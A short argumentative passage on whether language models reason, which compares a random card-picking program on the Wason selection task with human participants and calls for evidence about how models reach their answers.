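The fact that people make similar errors gives us no reason to believe that a model does reason. A program that picks two of Wason's four cards at random will be right one time in six, which is about as well as Lampinen and colleagues' participants did. By the same argument, the program's failures don't prove that it can't reason, yet it can't. We know this because we know how the program works, and we know that the participants can reason because of everything else they do. To show that a language model is more like the participants than the program, we need evidence about how it reaches its answers and what else it can do.
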